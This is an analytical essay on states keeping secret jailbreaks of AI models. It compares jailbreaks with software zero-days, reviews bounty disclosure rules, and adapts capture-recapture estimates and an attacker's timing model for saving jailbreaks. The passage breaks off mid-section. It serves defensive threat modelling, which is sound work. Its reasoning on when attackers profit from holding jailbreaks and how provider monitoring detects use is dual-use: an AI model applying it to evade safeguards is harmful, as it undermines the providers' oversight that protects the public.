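Outsiders seldom see a state's stock of software flaws. They saw part of one in August 2016, when an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that belonged to the Equation Group, a team widely believed to be part of the NSA. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, had described the Equation Group's malware in 2015, so outsiders already knew that the team was highly skilled, but not which flaws it held.

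In April 2017 the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in how Windows shares files. It let an attacker take over a computer remotely without its user doing anything. Microsoft had published a fix a month earlier, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, and no outside researcher had publicly reported the flaw before then. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years.

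Five years is close to the median life in RAND's data. But EternalBlue was exposed by a leak, not rediscovery, so the NSA might otherwise have kept it secret much longer. The leak gave the code to criminals and states alike, and in May 2017 the WannaCry worm used it to infect more than 200,000 computers, many in organisations that had not installed Microsoft's fix.

Herr and colleagues tried to estimate a collision rate from the leak. Someone else had previously discovered one of the five serious flaws in it, a rate of 20%. They warned against relying on this figure because nobody knows what share of the NSA's stock had leaked. With only five flaws, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 72% even if the leak was a random sample, which it probably wasn't.

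In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that Buckeye, a hacking group widely linked to China, had been using a version of an Equation Group tool since March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Buckeye delivered the tool with an exploit of its own, which relied partly on a Windows flaw that the NSA's tools also used. Symantec thought Buckeye had most likely worked out the attack by studying one the NSA had carried out.

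For about a year, at least two states probably knew about the same flaw while the public did not, so by RAND's definition it was still alive. None of the developers RAND interviewed believed that any of their exploits had died because a customer used it, but they would have had no way to notice if another state had secretly learned of a flaw through that use. A state can evidently learn a secret technique by being attacked with it or by watching someone else's network, even if it lacks the skill to discover the technique itself.

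### China's reporting rule

A state can also use the law to collect other people's discoveries. Since September 1, 2021, China has required companies that supply network products there, including software, to report any flaw they learn of to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rule generally bars researchers from publishing a flaw before a fix exists, or from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

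A researcher who privately warns a maker may therefore also be informing the Chinese government. The ministry learns of the flaw before the public does, and often before a fix is ready. A 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the reports reach bodies connected with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. In December 2021 the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for not promptly reporting the Log4Shell flaw, which one of the company's engineers had found and reported to the software's American maintainers.

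It is harder to show that Chinese hackers use flaws obtained this way. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule probably explained a rise in zero-day attacks by groups based in China. The timing fits, but those groups were also improving for other reasons, and an attack seldom reveals where the attacker learned of the flaw.

The rule mostly gives the state fresh flaws that will soon be fixed. A service could use them for quick attacks, but they would be of little use in a long-term stockpile. The rule predates ChatGPT and does not mention jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether a Chinese AI developer would have to report one. A company whose models share weaknesses with Chinese models should still consider that a jailbreak reported to a Chinese developer may reach the state.

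### AI-assisted discovery in 2026

RAND and the Harvard team collected their data before AI models could find serious flaws. By 2026, maintainers of widely used software were seeing a very different pattern.

Willy Tarreau, who handles security reports for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, wrote in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week two years earlier. In early 2026, he wrote, it was receiving five to ten a day, and most of them were correct. Every day, different people also reported the same bug, which he said had never happened before. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List*.

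Other projects have also received repeat reports of the same flaws. On a public security mailing list, one participant argued that maintainers should treat any flaw found by an AI model as already public. Clemens Lang of Red Hat, which distributes Linux, supported the argument, saying that several independent groups using AI had reported the same flaws while the details were still confidential. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, replied that people were reporting "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs more than once.

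That is more than two and a half times the Harvard team's overall rate, which measures roughly the same thing. But it is one developer's impression of one project. Some of the kernel's duplicates also concern flaws that maintainers had fixed weeks earlier, and these are not evidence of how long a flaw stays secret.

Torvalds is probably right about the cause. People who independently give the same code to the same model are likely to get many of the same answers, so flaws that common tools find easily should soon stop being secret. Many of these flaws would not interest a state. TechSpot reported that the vast majority of the kernel's documented flaws are low priority or affect obsolete drivers and features that developers have long advised against using.

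AI has also found flaws that people had missed for years. The blog post *AI Bug Reports* describes a nine-year-old Linux flaw that an AI tool found in under an hour and another that had been in the code for 23 years. Flaws that had survived many human searches were the most durable part of a stock like BUSBY's, but AI may now be able to find them.

If AI tripled the rate at which outsiders expose the flaws in a state's stock, the flaws' mean life would fall from 6.9 years to 2.3 under RAND's model. Nobody has measured the real change. States can also use AI to replace the flaws they lose, and they may build exploits in much less than the 22 days that BUSBY's developers needed. A state's stock might therefore stay the same size while its contents change much faster. A state that uses only public models will often find the same flaws as everyone else. Its discoveries will last longer if it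 has private models, or experts who know where to direct its models.

### How jailbreaks differ from software flaws

Jailbreaks resemble zero-days in that a finder can keep them secret, sell them, or lose them after someone else independently finds the same flaw. The two differ in four ways that affect how long a jailbreak stays useful.

| Property | Software flaw | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting fix | A patch usually removes the flaw for good, but only where users install it | The company can protect everyone at once, but variants often still work |
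| Transfer | Mostly limited to one product and others that share its code | Often works on later versions and on other companies' models |
| Provider's view of use | The maker usually sees nothing | The company can see every request, unless attackers run the model themselves |
| Shelf life | Often years | Probably weeks or months for a particular prompt, longer for a technique |

**Lasting fixes.** Users are slow to install patches, so a state can use a software flaw against careless targets long after the flaw becomes public. RAND cites research that found nearly a million computers still infected with the Conficker worm six years after its discovery. An AI company can change its safeguards for all its customers within minutes, so a state can't rely on some of them being slow to update. But an AI company often has to train a classifier on examples of an attack and hope that it also recognises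 the variants, whereas a software maker usually knows which lines of code are wrong.

Software flaws sometimes carry over from one product to another. BUSBY had an exploit for Microsoft code that another company had copied into its own product, and the exploit kept working on the copy after Microsoft fixed the flaw. Jailbreaks often carry over too. For example, the old DeepSeek prompt worked unchanged on the next version. One public report can alert several companies to the same weakness, but a company that never hears of the report, or ignores it, stays vulnerable. A company should track each jailbreak technique across the industry and record separately where it still works.

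The NSA could use EternalBlue for years because Microsoft couldn't see the computers it was used on. An attacker who jailbreaks a commercial model has to send every request to the company that runs it, which gives the company repeated chances to discover the jailbreak and try to block it. A state that uses a jailbreak heavily will therefore probably lose it sooner than one would expect from RAND's figures. A state that saves it for an important operation may keep it longer, but the jailbreak could stop working before then. None of this applies to open-weight models, which a state can run on its own computers.

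**Shelf life.** Even an undiscovered jailbreak can fail when the company retrains the model or replaces a classifier for unrelated reasons. Zero-days can be lost in a similar way, and code rewrites had removed 21 of BUSBY's 207 flaws. The risk depends on how often the product changes. In a separate report, RAND found that makers issue minor software updates every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems. AI companies release new models every few months and can change the safeguards at any time.

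Maintaining a working stock is therefore a continuing expense. RAND estimated in the same report that a US programme would need to spend $125 million to $375 million over five years to maintain at least five working cyber weapons. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about how long flaws last. The estimate works out to $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year, far more than the price of a typical exploit, although a cyber weapon includes much more than an exploit. If jailbreaks expire within months, a state that wants one ready at all times has to keep finding new ones, and how quickly its team can replace them matters more than how many it has already found.

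## Estimating the jailbreaks that are kept secret

A state that must keep replacing its jailbreaks may still hold several at any one time. Many people who find jailbreaks never publish them, so a company cannot learn how many the state holds by counting published ones. The company can make a rough estimate by comparing what independent teams find, which indicates how many jailbreaks they all missed, or by working out when an attacker would rather save a jailbreak than use it.

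### Why findings go unpublished

Companies pay people who find jailbreaks to report them and, in most programmes, to keep them secret. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed information on biological threats. Participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they may not disclose a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, which in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

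The companies have a good reason for some secrecy, since a criminal could use a jailbreak that becomes public before it is fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but object that the agreements last indefinitely, and argue that the terms now protect the companies' reputations more than the public. They would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let finders describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed.

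| Company and subject | How an outsider can report a jailbreak | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological | Bounty for accepted applicants, or a public form | Bounty findings only with consent |
| Anthropic, cyber (Fable 5) | Open programme, unpaid | Findings, once the timing is agreed |
| OpenAI, biological | Private bounty for accepted applicants | Nothing covered by the agreement |
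| Google | Feedback buttons inside the product | No agreement to sign |
| SpaceXAI, maker of Grok | An email address | No agreement to sign |

Anthropic opened the cyber programme after the dispute over Fable 5, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the programme's openness better than the severity of the risk does. They also write that a finder who is outside the bounties, or refuses to sign, has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak for biological or chemical weapons. This claim is slightly too strong, because Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* has a form for universal jailbreaks on biological threats. OpenAI's public bounty for safety problems excludes jailbreaks, although the company sometimes runs private campaigns on particular harms (OpenAI, 2026).

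Google has given the fullest reasons for not paying for jailbreaks. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Brown and Jaycox (2024) wrote that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, that it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are duplicates, and that any model may have infinitely many. They also wrote that Google buys "bugs, not silence", so researchers may publish after giving reasonable notice. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that Google later launched a separate bounty for AI flaws, which also excluded jailbreaks. Google's *How we’re securing the AI frontier* explains that the feedback buttons record the user's context and the model version, which engineers need to diagnose the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons but found no way to describe a method and got no confirmation that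 anyone had received their report. They suspect that some companies also fear lawsuits, since a record of a known danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence, but they have no direct evidence that this is why reports go unanswered.

Some finders hold results back because they consider them dangerous, as FAR.AI and Icaro Lab did. An attacker who intends to use a jailbreak has no reason to tell anyone about it. Other finders may sell theirs. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that a finder might turn to the black market if there are no well-paid legitimate channels. OpenAI's $50,000 is at the bottom of the range that governments typically paid for software exploits in RAND's study, but nobody knows how often people sell jailbreaks, or for how much.

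The reason a jailbreak is kept secret affects which companies can fix it. If a finder reports one to Anthropic under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic can fix it without the public ever hearing of it. The same jailbreak may work on a competitor's model, and the competitor gets no warning. Bounties can keep many reports secret in this way. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) mentions 113 jailbreak reports from a single Anthropic bounty, though not every report describes a working attack. Jailbreaks that their finders have sold or saved are hidden from every company, so only these are part of the hidden stock for all of them.

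Published jailbreaks are also probably weaker on average than unpublished ones, because bounties pay for universal jailbreaks and researchers redact the dangerous ones. Some hobbyists post strong jailbreaks for fame, which reduces this bias but does not remove it.

### Estimating the total from overlaps

Ecologists estimate how many animals live in a place by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many animals in a second catch are marked. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) describes this method, using frogs in a pond, as a way to think about software flaws that nobody has found yet.

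For jailbreaks, two independent teams search the same model. Team A finds n₁ jailbreaks, team B finds n₂, and m of them are on both lists. If B was equally likely to find any jailbreak, then the share of B's finds that A also made, m/n₂, should be close to the share of all N jailbreaks that A found, n₁/N. It follows that:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose team A finds 20 jailbreaks and team B finds 15, 5 of which team A also found. Team A found a third of team B's jailbreaks, so its 20 are probably about a third of the total, which would be about 60. Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 5 = 30, so about 60 − 30 = 30 remain unseen.

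Small overlaps make this estimate unreliable. With four matches the estimated total would be 75, and with six it would be 50. Geer recommends a correction for small samples, ((n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1)) − 1, which gives 55 here. The usual 95% interval runs from the 30 already found to about 83, so there could be almost no jailbreaks left to find or more than 50.

The 30 unseen jailbreaks are ones that someone could find, but a state may not have found any of them. To estimate how many it has, the company must make assumptions about the state's search. A state team that is as good as A and works independently would find about a third of the 60 jailbreaks, including about 10 of the 30 that neither A nor B has seen. With ten times A's effort and no diminishing returns, its chance of missing any given jailbreak would be (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%, so it would find nearly all 30. If it uses methods unknown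 to both teams, it may also have jailbreaks outside the 60.

### Why the estimate is often too low

Some jailbreaks are harder to find than others, but the formula assumes they are all equally easy, so its estimate can be too low. Suppose a model has 100 jailbreaks. Each team has a 90% chance of finding each of the 10 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 90 hard ones. Each team then finds about 9 easy ones and 9 hard ones, or 18 in total. The two teams will share about 8 of the easy ones but only about one of the hard ones, so m is 9 and the estimate is 18 × 18 / 9 = 36. Together the teams have found 27, so the company would conclude that 9 jailbreaks remain unseen, when the true number is 73. Nearly all of those are hard ones, which a patient state is more likely to find than a hobbyist.

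Shared methods and shared AI tools also make the estimate of the remaining jailbreaks too low, because they increase the overlap. Specialisation can make the estimate too high. For example, if A concentrates on biology and B on hacking, they will share few jailbreaks even when each has found nearly all of those in its own field.

Fixes also push the estimate up. Suppose the true total is 60 and A reports 20 jailbreaks, of which the company fixes 10 before B starts. If B finds a quarter of the jailbreaks that still work, it finds 12 or 13 of the remaining 50, only two or three of which A also found. The formula then gives about 100. The teams therefore have to attack the same frozen version of the model.

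A company that prefers to fix jailbreaks as they come in can use a different calculation, which Geer calls removal-capture. The company runs two searches of equal length and fixes the jailbreaks found in the first before starting the second. If the first search finds 20 and the second finds 15, the second found a quarter fewer because the fixes had removed a quarter of the jailbreaks. The original total was therefore about 80, and about 45 have not been found. The calculation fails if the fixes leave variants working, or if the team gets better at searching between the two searches.

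### When two jailbreaks are the same

The overlap depends on when two jailbreaks count as the same, and there is no natural rule for deciding this. FAR.AI built the attacks in its *AI Security Leaderboard* from 67 techniques, including 23 core techniques that can each carry a harmful request alone. The 63 random and 385 expert combinations that worked on Grok 4.5 came from more than 100 million, so probably few or none appear in both sets. If none did, Geer's corrected formula would give a total of about 24,700 universal jailbreaks. If jailbreaks that relied on the same core technique counted as the same, the total could not exceed 23.

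Both counts are valid, and which one applies depends on the defence. A classifier that recognises only exact prompts has to block thousands of jailbreaks, but there are at most a couple of dozen for a company that can block a whole technique. For a threat model, the best unit is probably the weakness that a single fix would remove. To decide whether two attacks match, companies could use a measure from FAR.AI. It leaves out any components that all the attacks have in common, then divides the number the two attacks share by the number that appear in either. Two attacks with four remaining components each and two in common would score 2/6, or a third. The company would still have to choose a cut-off, and should report how much the total changes with it.

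Matching errors can ruin an estimate without any visible sign. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested versions of the overlap method by estimating how many AI agent actions were missing from incomplete logs when the true number was known. In a live test, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs that remained after 23 of the 300 planned runs were set aside. In simulations of two settings, the interval contained the true number about 95% of the time in both when records were matched by an exact identifier, but 89% of the time in one and 40% in the other when they were matched by what the action had done. Jailbreaks have no identifiers, so companies would have to match them by what they do, which is less reliable.

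There may also be no fixed total to estimate. Google's engineers raised the possibility that the number of jailbreaks is infinite, and *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that any modern software in use always contains more undiscovered flaws. A company can avoid much of this problem by estimating something narrower, such as how many separate weaknesses a skilled team could find in one version of a model in 500 hours. If the teams attacked the same frozen version and covered the same subjects, the main remaining errors tend to make the estimate too low, so the company can treat it as a rough minimum.

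### When an attacker would save a jailbreak

The overlap method leaves open whether a state that finds a jailbreak will keep it or use it and risk exposing it. In July 2026, the blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* proposed a simple model of this choice. An attacker who waits may lose the jailbreak if the company improves its safeguards or someone else reports the same weakness. But models keep improving, so a jailbreak that still works next year will unlock more capabilities.

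The model has two parameters. The half-life h is the number of months in which the chance that the jailbreak still works falls by half. The other, τ (tau), is the number of months in which the capability of AI models doubles. The post assumes that each doubling adds one unit of value, so that a jailbreak worth $100 today is worth $200 after τ months and $300 after 2τ. An attacker who waits d months can then expect:

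2^(−d/h) × (1 + d/τ)

Waiting a little longer costs the attacker a fraction ln 2/h of the expected value per month, through the risk of losing the jailbreak, and adds a fraction 1/(τ + d) through better models. The attacker should wait until the two are equal, which happens when:

d = h/ln 2 − τ

If this is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately. The post sets τ to 4.3 months, which is the recent doubling time for the length of task that AI models can complete, according to the evaluation organisation METR.

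| Half-life | Best delay | Chance that it still works by then | Expected value, relative to using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About a day | 99% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 |

If jailbreaks have a half-life of a year, the attacker should hold this one despite a slightly more than even chance of losing it, because it would be worth about four times as much if it survived. A state that found one such jailbreak a month and held each for 13 months would have about nine working ones at any time. With a half-life of three months, it would have practically none in reserve.

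If exact prompts work for only weeks or months but techniques last longer, a state has good reason to save techniques but little reason to save prompts. It might also wait for a particular model to come out before using them. The attacks a company sees in the months before a major release would then be a poor guide to those it will face afterwards.

### Testing the timing model

The post contains no observations of states saving jailbreaks. Its author thinks it reasonably likely that some very well-funded groups do so, by analogy with software exploits. The answer therefore depends heavily on the assumptions. The figures below all assume a half-life of 12 months and a delay of 13 months.

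The post assumes that a jailbreak's value grows linearly, by a fixed amount each month, and acknowledges that this could be wrong in either direction. If the value instead doubles every 4.3 months, it always grows faster than the chance of survival falls, and the attacker should wait forever. If the value stops growing once it has doubled, the attacker should wait only 4.3 months. For a state, the relevant value is what the jailbroken model adds to free models and the state's own staff. This may grow slowly or not at all, because free models are also improving.

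The model assumes that the attacker collects the value once. A real intelligence service can use a jailbreak for months, but using it helps the company notice it. Suppose that regular use cuts the half-life from 12 months to 3, and that the attacker collects value for as long as the jailbreak works. The best delay is then (12 − 3)/ln 2 − 4.3, or about 8.7 months. If careful use does not shorten the half-life at all, the attacker gains nothing by waiting. Good monitoring could therefore give states more reason to save their jailbreaks, because it makes using them riskier.

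The half-life includes the chance that someone else finds the jailbreak, but the model ignores how a rival would respond to the same incentives. If two services hold the same jailbreak and each fears that the other will expose it, neither can count on the full 12-month half-life. If the rival adds as much risk as all the other causes together, the half-life falls to six months and the best delay to 4.4 months. Jailbreaks that many teams could find are therefore poor candidates for saving, so the hidden stock should consist mainly of ones that are hard to find, which the overlap method is worst at counting.

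Assuming that attackers gain nothing from learning early makes the best delay look too long. Intelligence is often worth more today than next year, and officers who practise on current models will be better prepared for later ones. If results lose 5% of their value with each month of delay, the best delay falls to about five months. An attacker who waits also has to check occasionally that the jailbreak still works, which means sending it to the company that is trying to detect it.

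The model also assumes that companies strengthen their safeguards when they discover an attack. If a company doesn't, attackers can use a jailbreak openly without losing it, as with the DeepSeek prompt that worked unchanged on the next version. Attackers then have no need to keep jailbreaks for that company's models secret, so a large hidden stock is unlikely.

Most of these corrections shorten the delay. A company should treat the 13-month figure as a sign that saving jailbreaks can be rational under plausible conditions, not as a forecast of what states do.

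### Data that would make the methods usable

OpenAI and Anthropic both collect universal jailbreaks on biological threats, so two lists already exist. The companies could test each submission on the other's model and count the matches. They would need a shared rule for what counts as the same jailbreak, and non-disclosure agreements that allow the exchange. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the Frontier Model Forum has brokered an agreement that lets Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other members share such information, but the public cannot see how much they use it.

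Reward rules also discourage duplicate submissions, which the overlap method depends on. Anthropic pays only for novel jailbreaks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 programme reserved its $25,000 for the first universal one, so someone who suspects that another participant was first has little reason to submit. A small payment for a second independent discovery would help, as would a record of the methods each participant used.

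Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to publish how often people report jailbreaks in each model, how severe they are and how long the fixes take. The time to fix limits how long an attacker can use a jailbreak after the company learns of it. It doesn't measure how long the jailbreak had worked before then, which is also an input to the timing model.

**Survival across versions.** A company can estimate the half-life of its jailbreaks by trying old ones on each new model. If 28 out of 40 still work after six months, the half-life is about 12 months, and if only 10 do, it is 3 months. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI's expert found fell from 10 to none in biology but stayed similar or rose in the other four fields. Those totals aren't enough to estimate a half-life, because they don't show whether the same jailbreaks survived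 in the four fields or new ones replaced them.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) gives a reason to track each jailbreak separately. Its twelve models had very similar average vulnerability, between 46% and 51% before corrections, but fell to different attacks. Retraining could therefore disable a state's secret jailbreak by chance, even if the new model is no safer overall. People should also check an automatic judge's results, because human annotators in the study confirmed only about 60% of the successes the judge had counted. With that error rate, many jailbreaks that no longer work would appear to still work.

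Jailbreaks that a company knows about are a biased sample, because its staff have tried to block them, and secret ones probably last longer. The company can partly correct for this by trying each newly reported jailbreak on archived versions of its models and safeguards. If a jailbreak reported in November also works on the version from March, any state that found it in March had at least eight months to use it or save it.

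## Learning from past estimates of secret capabilities

A company rarely finds out whether its estimate of a state's secret jailbreaks was right. Historians can more often check estimates of older secret capabilities, because governments have released papers, defectors have talked and inspectors have searched factories. These cases show how far ahead of public researchers secret services have been, and which mistakes led outsiders to overestimate or underestimate a state's capabilities.

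### Secret services that were ahead

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, for example by courier. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way to avoid this, called public-key cryptography. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised RSA, a public-key system that much of the internet still uses. Outsiders saw no sign of earlier work and treated both as new discoveries.

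Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, already had both. According to the publisher O'Reilly, James Ellis described the concept in an internal report in 1970, Clifford Cocks followed with a variant of RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson wrote further reports in 1974 and 1976. GCHQ did not tell the public until 1997. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted the claim, and Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* noted that experts did too, even though a claim made that late invites suspicion. The mathematics site The Aperiodical reported that GCHQ's director later published two of Ellis's 1970 papers.

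Britain gained little from discovering public-key cryptography first. Computers were slow, and neither GCHQ nor the NSA, which GCHQ had told about the idea, made much use of it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* credits Diffie and Hellman with the foundation of most security protocols on today's internet. A secret service can evidently make a discovery years before others do and still not recognize its uses.

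Another case is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed and the US government adopted in 1977. Outsiders knew that the NSA had advised on the design, that the key was short, and that IBM would not explain how it had chosen the cipher's central tables. Many suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness in them. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking ciphers, and DES resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith of IBM explained in 1994 that the design team had known the method by 1974 and had chosen the tables to withstand it. IBM had kept the method secret after talking to the NSA, which also knew it and didn't want to reveal it.

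The critics were right that the NSA knew something they didn't, but wrong about what it had done to the tables. They were also right that the key was too short. In 1977 Diffie and Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours. The designers' lead also had limits. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published another general method of attack, linear cryptanalysis, and the designers had apparently not strengthened the tables against it.

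In May 2012 security researchers revealed Flame, a spying program that had infected computers mostly in the Middle East. The Washington Post attributed it to the United States and Israel. Flame could pose as a Windows update because its makers had forged a Microsoft certificate. They did this by constructing two different files with the same MD5 fingerprint, a short value computed from a file's contents by an old method. Marc Stevens, a Dutch cryptographer, analysed the forgery and found that it relied on an unpublished variant of the attack.

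The forged certificate dated from early 2010, so Flame's makers had the variant for at least two years before outsiders saw it. But Stevens and colleagues had published an attack of the same general kind in 2007, and in 2008 a team that included him used it to forge a certificate. The public lower bound on what states could do therefore already included this kind of attack, but Microsoft had left one of its licensing services using MD5.

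| Discovery | Known in secret | Published | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept of public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years |
| RSA | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| Diffie-Hellman key exchange | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | At least 16 years |
| Flame's variant of the MD5 attack | 2010 or earlier | 2012 | At least 2 years, but a similar attack was public from 2007 |

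Averaging these leads would give a company a meaningless number because the conditions behind them differed. Hardly any academics worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, so secret services had little competition. By 2007 many academics were attacking MD5, and the secret technique used by Flame's makers was a variation on a published idea. Jailbreaking in 2026 looks more like MD5 research in 2007, since many people do it publicly and some test models before release. That is a reason to expect shorter leads than IBM and the NSA had, although five discoveries are too few to establish a trend.

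### Estimates that were too high

The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. American analysts could track Soviet missile tests and hear the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boast about mass production, but US spy planes had photographed only part of the country. In August 1958 the US intelligence agencies judged, in a joint National Intelligence Estimate, that the Soviet Union had the technical and industrial capability to have 100 intercontinental missiles ready in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. The supposed Soviet lead, known as the "missile gap", became an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

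Satellites then photographed the launch sites. In September 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. Historians now usually count four launchers. The 1958 figures described what Soviet factories could produce if the government made missiles a priority, but many Americans read them as a forecast. Khrushchev chose to build very few of the first, clumsy model and wait for better ones.

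It is easy to repeat this mistake of inferring intent from capacity with jailbreaks. The discovery-rate model gave a maximum of about 70 universal jailbreaks for a team of twenty people working for a year. A state can afford twenty people, but a company should write down a separate probability that any state has assigned them to this task.

Writing down a probability helps only if readers understand it in the same way. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office in the 1950s and 1960s, learned this from a 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a State Department official had read the phrase as something much lower. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In 1964 he proposed fixed meanings:

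| Phrase | Probability | Margin Kent allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points either way |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

"A state could well have a jailbreak for this model", like "a serious possibility", doesn't specify a probability. An engineer might read it as 20% and a lawyer as 80%, and both would sign the document despite disagreeing about how likely the jailbreak is.

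Iraq shows that numbers and clear wording are not enough. In October 2002, another National Intelligence Estimate stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Analysts knew that Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, had lied to United Nations inspectors in the 1990s and was buying aluminium tubes that might be used to enrich uranium. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stocks and ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

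In 1991 inspectors had found that Iraq was much closer to a nuclear weapon than the agencies had believed. The analysts did not want to miss such a programme again, so they tended to choose the most alarming reading of each ambiguous clue. They also explained missing evidence as a product of Iraqi deception, according to a 2005 presidential commission, so a search that found nothing could not have changed their minds.

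US agencies now require analysts to state likelihood and confidence separately. Likelihood is the probability that a claim is true, and confidence is how good the evidence for that probability is. An analyst can say with high confidence that a coin toss has a 50% chance of heads. A company might also estimate a 50% chance that a particular intelligence service can jailbreak its newest model, but with low confidence, because a single good report could change the estimate to 10% or 90%. The company could write, for example, "At least one state probably (about 75%) has an unreported universal jailbreak for this model. Our confidence is low because we have tested the model for only 200 hours."

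The 2002 estimate expressed high confidence that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. Much of the biological case came from one defector, codenamed Curveball, whom German intelligence did not let the American agencies question before the war. Analysts who had seen a dozen reports that all came from Curveball had seen only one piece of evidence. A company that reads about a jailbreak in a post, a news story and a vendor's blog also has only one piece of evidence if all three rely on the same screenshot.

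### A programme that outsiders missed

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of it belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation that officially did civilian research. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected an accident at a military laboratory and complained publicly, but many Western scientists found the official explanation plausible. American and British agencies had little idea how large the programme was.

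Western officials learned more about the Soviet biological weapons programme in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Biopreparat's former deputy head, Ken Alibek, moved to the United States in 1992 and told officials there about the programme, which had employed tens of thousands of people. Also in 1992, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

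Outsiders had heard nothing of a Soviet biological weapons programme and concluded that there wasn't one. Many had also assumed that the Soviet government thought as they did. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it thought they had little military use, so a vast Soviet programme seemed pointless. An AI company makes a similar assumption if it concludes that no state would bother to jailbreak its model because free models are nearly as good.

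In Iraq, analysts gave too little weight to the lack of evidence for a secret programme, while in the Soviet case outsiders gave it too much. The correct weight depends on d, the probability that outsiders would have noticed a programme if it existed. If false alarms are impossible, a lack of evidence multiplies the odds that the programme exists by 1 − d.

United Nations inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections in Iraq in the four months before the war. Suppose an analyst was 90% sure beforehand that Iraq had stockpiles, and thought the inspectors had a 70% chance of finding them if they existed. When the inspectors found none, the analyst's odds should have fallen from 9 to 1 to 2.7 to 1, or 73%, which in Kent's terms is a move from "almost certain" to "probable". If outsiders had only a 10% chance of noticing the Soviet programme, an analyst who was 90% sure it existed should have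 moved only to 89% after seeing no sign of it.

A jailbreaking team would be much harder to notice than Biopreparat. It needs no factories or test sites, and twenty people can keep a secret more easily than tens of thousands. A company that has heard nothing about such a team should lower its estimate of what states can do only slightly, unless it can show that its own monitoring would probably have caught the team's requests.

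### An extrapolation that worked

In 2015 a group of academics used their own and others' computations to estimate what a state could do. Their paper, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, announced Logjam, an attack on the Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line. An eavesdropper can recover the key by solving a problem called a discrete logarithm, which gets harder as the prime number involved gets longer. At the time, many servers used 1,024-bit primes.

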